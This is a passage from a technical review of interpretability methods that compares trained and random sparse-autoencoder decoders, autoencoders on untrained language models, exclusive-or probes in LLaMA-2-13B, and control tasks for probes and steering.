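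These experiments show directly that a trained autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well even when most of its directions are wrong. They also test a hard case. The compressed-sensing formula $k\log(m/k)$ estimates how many dimensions are needed to recover $k$ active features out of $m$. Here it gives about 100, which is all the dimensions available, even before its constant factor. For 160 active features out of 73,728, it gives about 980, well below Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, though correlations between real features could make recovery harder. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with related features, TopK again matched the true directions best. This advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of the other architectures.

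Imperfect trained decoders can still contain useful information. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a trained TopK decoder as the starting point for a slower method of learning a dictionary. The dictionary's match to the true features began at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds. A random dictionary began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Both eventually arrived at the same solution, so starting from the trained decoder only saved time.

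### Tests that tell trained and frozen decoders apart

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new autoencoder and comparing them on each score. Some other tests already show larger differences.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a book to someone. The model should answer "Mary". The test changes a detail, such as one of the names, by adding and removing a few dictionary features, then compares the effect with that of replacing the whole activation vector. According to a later paper by Shi and colleagues, a frozen decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained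 dictionaries.

The limit on the number of features probably matters. Makelov and colleagues point out that editing is trivial if one can change many features in a dense sum of random ones. RAVEL's score does not count how many latents an edit changes, so a dictionary can score well even if it spreads each fact over many of them. The two tests also use different models and tasks, so the limit may not be the whole explanation.

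Noël measured how much switching off one latent changes a model's predictions, relative to the size of the change in the activations. The median effect was about twice as large for a trained dictionary as for an untrained one, but only 1.19 times as large as for a soft-frozen one. In a more closely matched comparison, the ratio was 1.11 against a decoder limited to cosine 0.8 and 1.36 against one limited to 0.9, though the first ratio was too close to 1 to rule out no difference. The trained decoder's advantage was larger under the stricter limit, as one would expect if soft-frozen decoders learn a substantial part of what free ones do.

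*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether two autoencoders trained from different random starts learn features with the same effects, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one feature's contribution from the activations, then separately removed the contribution of its closest match in another autoencoder, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between trained autoencoders, 12–70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder.

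Geometry nearly guarantees the zero. At the layer where the edit takes place, Li's criterion requires the two directions to have a cosine of at least 0.87. In a dictionary of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest match to a given feature has a cosine of only about 0.13. The result therefore doesn't show that random dictionaries are useless. The 12–70% agreement between separately trained autoencoders is more informative, because it must come from something they share, such as the model's activations or the training method. Random matches between trained features also failed every time.

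Li's versions differed less clearly in reconstruction. In SigLIP, the random decoders left 14% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10% for the trained ones, but the random decoders used an average of 929 active latents per token instead of 223. When the number of active latents can change during training, as it could here, a random dictionary can make up for poor directions by using more of them. Comparisons of reconstruction scores therefore need to account for sparsity.

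Agreement between runs also depends on how long training lasts. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited computing power, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoders from different runs are still almost as dissimilar as random dictionaries, with similarity within 1.5% of the random baseline. This fits with the early plateau that Korznikov and colleagues observed, and it means that reconstruction error levelling off is a poor sign that the directions have settled.

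### Random masks with learned values

Freezing part of a dictionary can also save memory. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, fixes the positions of the decoder's nonzero weights but learns their values. Each latent gets a random set of $d$ positions out of the $n$ entries in an activation vector, and all its other decoder weights stay at zero. The encoder uses the same weights as the decoder, so each latent also reads only those $d$ entries. The method is named after expander graphs because any small group of latents together covers many different positions.

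The mask limits how closely a latent can match a feature. If the feature is spread evenly over all $n$ entries, the highest possible cosine similarity is $\sqrt{d/n}$. The table gives this limit beside results for Pythia-70M with 4,096 latents, 64 of them active. Relative error is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the activation vector. Setting the activations to zero raises the model's loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids.

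| Positions per latent | Highest cosine with an evenly spread feature | Relative error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 512 (ordinary autoencoder) | 1 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

By this measure, a latent with 200 positions has about as much freedom as one in a soft-frozen decoder, and it performs nearly as well as an unrestricted latent. Two language models rated the coherence of 25 latents from each version on a scale from 1 to 5. Latents with 200 positions averaged 3.7 and those from the ordinary autoencoder averaged 3.6, a difference within the margin of error. Latents with seven positions averaged 2.8.

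The number of learned decoder values falls most in bigger models. In Qwen2.5-3B, using seven positions per latent reduces it by a factor of 293, and the autoencoder still recovers 0.83 of the loss, compared with 0.98 for an ordinary one. Loss recovered is a lenient measure, though, because its baseline is setting all the activations to zero, which is extremely damaging. The relative error is 0.76, so more than half of the squared length is missing from the reconstruction.

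Mendoza-Smith also tested whether the choice of positions matters. In one control on Pythia-70M, latents were grouped into separate blocks, and all the latents in a block used the same 200 positions. Compared with a random mask, this raised the relative error from 0.42 to 0.52 and the share of latents that were never active from 0.7% to 6.2%. A mask based on the data did better than a random one. Keeping the 200 largest weights of each latent in a trained autoencoder, then training again, reduced the relative error to 0.36.

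Another way to save memory is to train a smaller ordinary dictionary. A dictionary of 240 unrestricted latents has as many learned decoder values as one of 16,384 latents with 30 positions each. In Pythia-70M, the random mask did better than a smaller ordinary dictionary, but in Llama-3.2-1B the 240 unrestricted latents recovered 0.77 of the loss and the 16,384 masked latents recovered 0.71. Most of that gap came from the encoder. When Mendoza-Smith replaced both encoders with a version of matching pursuit, the unrestricted latents scored 0.772 and the masked latents 0.765.

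## What untrained networks and probes can show

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The reverse experiment is to randomise the language model and train the autoencoder normally. If the autoencoder still finds features that are easy to describe, they must come from the text, the architecture or the autoencoder, because the model's layers have learned nothing.

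### Autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap and colleagues ran this experiment on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions and a noise control.

| Version | Weights of the layers | Input vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Re-randomised | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | random, but the same at every occurrence |
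| Re-randomised except embeddings | random, as above | learned |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting values | random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Noise control | learned | a new random vector at every occurrence |

Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and kept 32 latents active per token. Most runs used 100 million tokens of web text, and a smaller number of runs with a billion tokens gave similar results. As in the tests already described, a language model wrote a description of each latent. In this test, it then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were ones that activate the latent. Guessing would score 0.5.

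In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The randomised versions' reconstruction scores were also closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. The step-0 version differed from the trained model more than the re-randomised ones did, possibly because training changes the overall size of the weights and re-randomising preserves it. If so, a random baseline can look worse than it should when its weights are on the wrong scale.

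The noise control has trained layers but does not score high, so trained layers alone are not enough for a high score. The high-scoring versions all have a stable vector for each token. That is enough to produce a latent that is active only on the word "span", and a description of such a latent is easy to write and check.

This may also help explain why the randomised versions of the smallest models scored clearly lower than the trained ones. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The autoencoder for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, too few to give each token its own, while the one for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144, or about five per token. Heap and colleagues similarly suspect that latents become more specific as autoencoders grow.

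To measure how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens, they took the passages that activate it most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise. High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy at every layer. Only the trained models combined good scores with latents that became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

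Other interpretability researchers replied that the similar scores result from the scoring method. If most latents from a random model respond to single tokens, they will score well because they are easy to describe, and an average over 100 latents doesn't show how simple they are. Heap and colleagues largely agree that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, though they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

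The result may also depend on the data being language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that rare words tend to correspond to rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

### Sparse structure after random weights

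For a linear layer, it is easy to show that sparse structure survives random weights. Suppose that an activation vector is $a=\Phi z+e$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature values, the columns of $\Phi$ are the feature directions, and $e$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wa=(W\Phi)\,z+We$$

The list $z$ is the same as before, and only the directions and the noise have changed. A random $W$ roughly preserves the angles between the directions, so an autoencoder is about as likely to find the new directions as the old ones.

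A ReLU breaks this argument, so Heap and colleagues tested that case by experiment. They generated inputs from known sparse features, passed them through a random two-layer network, and trained autoencoders on both the inputs and the outputs. The true directions of the outputs are unknown, so they measured how sparse the latents could be at a given share of variance explained. They compared the results with those for Gaussian inputs that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features.

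The structured inputs allowed much sparser latents than the Gaussian ones, but the difference was small after both had passed through the random network. The network's outputs were fairly easy to describe with few latents, whatever the input. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method based on word co-occurrence, also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through the network. A good sparse reconstruction may therefore reflect the random network and provide little information about features in either the data or the model.

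It is unclear how far this applies to full-sized models. Reconstruction errors tended to increase with depth in the noise control, where Gaussian vectors pass through trained layers.

### A shuffled one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a clearer difference in an earlier comparison, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of the 512 feedforward neurons in a one-layer transformer. They then shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the values in each matrix but destroys their arrangement.

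Many latents from the shuffled model responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible descriptions for these latents. The trained model had latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and Arabic. It also had three for base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and two symbols. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, which can't be determined from a single token.

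Heap and colleagues report that automated scores also separated the trained and random one-layer models in the earlier work by Bricken and colleagues. Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Bricken and colleagues studied neurons, while Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, which carries each token's vector forward directly and so makes single-token latents easy to find. Bricken and colleagues also asked a language model to predict how active each latent would be on examples from across its whole range, which is harder than judging whether marked tokens activate a latent at all. Heap and colleagues found the clearest gap between trained and random models in their smaller models, which is consistent with the earlier one-layer result.

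Shuffling shows that single-token latents do not require training. The other latents may still not matter to the trained model, because their extra structure could be a by-product of training. Exclusive-or is a good example of this problem.

### Exclusive-or in LLaMA-2-13B

In 2024, interpretability researchers debated the surprising claim that a linear probe can read the exclusive-or of two unrelated features from a language model even if the model has no obvious use for it. The main experiment used true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes read the activation vector at the final full stop in layer 14 of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B.

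On held-out statements, the probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the exclusive-or of two features: whether the speaker was Alice and whether the statement contained "not". They were equally accurate on prompts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", where the combination's use is even less obvious.

The baseline accuracy for a linear probe is 75%, not 50%, because a probe that computes "Alice or not" is right for three of the four combinations. Only held-out accuracy is informative, because Cover's theorem implies that a linear probe with 5,120 activation entries as input can generally fit any labeling of the roughly 2,400 training statements.

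Shuffling the model's weights removed the effect. Probes could still read the speaker and the "not", but did no better than 75% on their exclusive-or. The universal-AND theorem describes random layers that make ANDs readable, and such layers can also make exclusive-or readable. But the theorem assumes that few features are active, and every word in a statement adds more. A probe with 2,400 examples may also miss a weak signal among 5,120 entries. The shuffled model's failure is therefore good evidence that training made the exclusive-or easier to read, but not that the information was absent without training.

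A small simulation supports the point about active features. It passed lists of random +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Exclusive-or was not readable when every entry was a separate feature, but it became readable when the list consisted of many copies of a shorter list, which leaves fewer distinct features in a network of the same width.

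#### Useful or incidental?

Training could make exclusive-or readable without the model needing it. One suggestion is that the model represents feature $a$ slightly differently when feature $b$ is present. For example, an attention head distributes a fixed total of attention, so if it attends to both "Alice" and "not", each may get less. Any such systematic difference makes exclusive-or linearly separable, by the same argument as for the four points of the square. Alternatively, the model may have learned many features that are each weakly correlated with "Alice and not", and the probe adds them up. Both accounts fit the shuffled result because they depend on learned structure.

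Some combinations probably are useful. The truth of "Oslo is not in Venezuela" is the exclusive-or of whether Oslo is in Venezuela and whether the sentence contains "not". A model might therefore learn a general way to combine features with negation. This doesn't explain why a model would combine unrelated features such as "true" and "banana". One proposed explanation is that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers use them, as in reservoir computing.

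For the odd pairs, at least, the exclusive-or signal is weak, which favours the incidental accounts. The features for "not" and the speaker appeared in the first and third principal components, which are among the directions along which the activations vary most. Their exclusive-or appeared only among the seventh to tenth components.

Strength also determines how much harm these extra combinations do to other probes. In the earlier example of the square, adding an exclusive-or coordinate 0.3 times as large as the others let 83% of a feature's signal carry over when the other feature changed. For a coordinate $r$ times as large, the share is

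$$\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2}$$

With $r=1$, nothing carries over and the probe performs at chance. With $r=\tfrac12$, 60% carries over, which is enough for correct answers if there is little noise. In LLaMA-2-13B, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred poorly to statements with it. These results are consistent with a weak exclusive-or of speaker and truth and a strong exclusive-or of negation and truth.

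#### What later work settled

The effect does not always appear. In a preliminary attempt to reproduce it with a different model, probes could tell who was speaking and whether an Amazon review was positive with over 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on the exclusive-or of the two. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, probes reportedly beat 75% only in the last layer, at around step 16,000 of training. The first attempt also changed the features and the type of text, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

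Another worry was that models might contain exponentially many such combinations. There are about $2^n$ exclusive-ors of two or more features among $n$ features. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that making all of them linearly readable, for every combination of feature values, takes at least about $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so it cannot do this for more than 24 features. The bound does not rule out making the exclusive-ors of every pair of features readable, and it is weaker if many combinations of feature values never occur in text, but a model cannot have the full set for hundreds of independent features.

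Newgas's toy model later provided a specific mechanism for the incidental accounts, in which the neurons that learned to compute AND also made exclusive-or readable. A language model that needs some combinations could therefore acquire others as a side effect. None of this shows whether LLaMA-2-13B uses the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", because reading a feature does not test whether the model uses it.

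### Control tasks for nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe, such as a random layer with a trained readout, can combine features that the network kept separate, and it can also benefit from patterns in the labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve without help from the representation. They trained the same probe on the same activations, but with randomly assigned labels. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

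In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to predict the answers to 12 simple tasks from the activations of six language models. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's top ten. For the control, Nadaf shuffled which answer went with which input.

| Task | Model | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
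| Colour of an object | all six | 0.82–0.88 | 0.88–0.99 |
| First letter of a word | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Capital of a country | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Capital of a country | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The probes for object colour scored very high, but the control in the last column did at least as well in all six models, so these scores are not evidence that the activations contain the colours. Only a few colours are common, so a probe that ignores the object and always lists the same ten will usually include the right one. For first letters, the score with the real labels was much higher than the control's, and label frequencies cannot explain the difference.

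The test inputs never appeared in training, so the probe could not have memorised their answers. But holding inputs out also made the test sets small. A fifth of the 85 objects is 17, so each test object accounts for about 0.06 of the score. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05, which is less than one object. The result for first letters is far above that threshold, but the result for capitals in Mistral is equivalent to about two countries in the test set.

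A control task cannot show where a feature was computed. Suppose the activations contain two features and a random layer computes their exclusive-or. The probe will score near 100% on the real labels and about 50% on shuffled ones, so it easily passes the control. Testing whether the network had already combined the features requires comparing this result with a baseline. The same random layer can be applied to an untrained copy's activations, as suggested earlier, or to the token embeddings, which the network's layers have not yet processed.

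### Which comparison rules out which explanation

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) matches each of its controls to one alternative explanation. The table includes several of these controls and two other comparisons.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Same probe on an untrained network | The text and architecture make the feature readable without learning |
| Same probe on the prompt's tokens alone | The probe only needs to know which words are present |
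| Same probe on random Gaussian numbers | A probe of this size can fit anything |
| Shuffled labels | The score comes from label frequencies or memorisation |
| Conditions absent from training | The probe depends on another feature that stayed fixed |
| Changing the activations | The feature is readable, but the model does not use it |
| Equally large random changes | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |

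He and colleagues applied the first four to subject–verb agreement in Pythia. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should choose "are", so its activations need to encode whether the subject is singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could detect this almost perfectly by training step 512 of 143,000. Probes on the prompt's tokens and on Gaussian numbers stayed near chance, and probes with shuffled labels scored below 56%.

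The token control depends on how the data is split. He and colleagues kept all the prompts about a given noun on the same side of the split between training and test, so a token probe cannot learn from a training prompt that "keys" is plural and use that on a test prompt. With a random split, the token probe could have scored well this way, and the hidden-state probe could have used the same shortcut.

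The Gaussian control is weaker than it looks because it mainly checks the procedure. The model's hidden state has 4,096 entries and the simplest agreement task has 320 prompts, so by Cover's count a probe could fit any training labels from random numbers. On held-out prompts, a probe trained on random numbers can hardly do better than chance unless the split is faulty.

Comparison with an untrained network is a stricter test, but it tests only the first explanation in the table. LLaMA's exclusive-or passes, since shuffling the weights made it unreadable, but it may still be a by-product. The test can also miss a feature that the trained model has learned to use, if that feature is equally readable before and after training. Single tokens, for example, are readable in a random model and obviously matter to a trained one.

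### From readable to used

At step 512, Pythia-6.9B chose between the singular and plural verb no better than chance, even though the probe read the subject's number almost perfectly. He et al. attribute such gaps between probe and output to the unembedding table, which is still learning to turn hidden states into predictions. In small models that they trained from scratch, raising only that table's learning rate closed a similar gap sooner. So a feature that a probe can read but the output does not yet reflect may affect the output later in training.

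The opposite mismatch also occurs, when adding a vector to a model's activations improves its answers but decoders can't read those answers from the activations. Nadaf took the average difference between activations with and without worked examples of a task, and added this vector to the activations for a prompt without examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on capitals to 88%. Before the change, applying the model's own unembedding table to its activations placed the right answer among the top ten in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. In five of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked even though none of the three decoders Nadaf tried could read the answer.

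This result may arise because the added vector causes later layers to look up the answer, rather than because the model was already using an answer hidden from every probe. The decoders read the activations before the vector was added. In Mistral, the share of object colours readable with the unembedding table rose from 1% to 92% after it was added. The scoring also differs, because a steered answer counts if it appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the decoders must identify its first token straight away.

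#### Why a successful change leaves doubt

A change to the activations can also work through a route that the model does not normally use. Nadaf cites earlier evidence of such "dormant pathways". For example, suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in normal use, although changing it would affect later layers.

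A probe along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ reads the feature perfectly. Suppose we take an input without the feature, $(-1,0)$, and replace its reading along $v$ with the reading from an input that has it. This adds $(1,1)$ and gives $(0,1)$. The second number has changed, so the output changes. The model never used the feature, even though a probe can read it along $v$ and changing the activations along $v$ affects the output.

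Many random directions together can also approximate a real feature's direction. As calculated earlier, the 160 closest of 73,728 random vectors explain about 41% of a target vector's squared length in 2,304 dimensions. Their sum therefore has a cosine of about 0.64 with the target. Moving the activations along this sum pushes them strongly towards the target feature, while the rest of the movement is nearly random and has a typical overlap of about 0.016 with any other given feature. Such an edit could change one fact while leaving others unchanged, even though none of the 160 vectors represents that fact.

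Good editing scores for a partly frozen autoencoder don't show that its individual latents are features of the model, partly because a successful edit only shows that the model responds to the total change. The dictionary may divide that change differently than the model does.

Testing latents one at a time is more demanding. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on activations, so it had no information about what later parts of the model did with them. So if a latent responds to DNA sequences and also makes DNA letters more likely in the output, the match is evidence about the model. As further evidence, switching off the DNA latent made the model worse at predicting DNA, and fixing a latent at a high value made the model write the kind of text that normally activates it.

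To test the match more widely, they had a language model predict, from a description based on the text that activates a latent, which tokens the latent would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test has no equivalent in an untrained network, because the network's output is noise whether or not one changes its activations.
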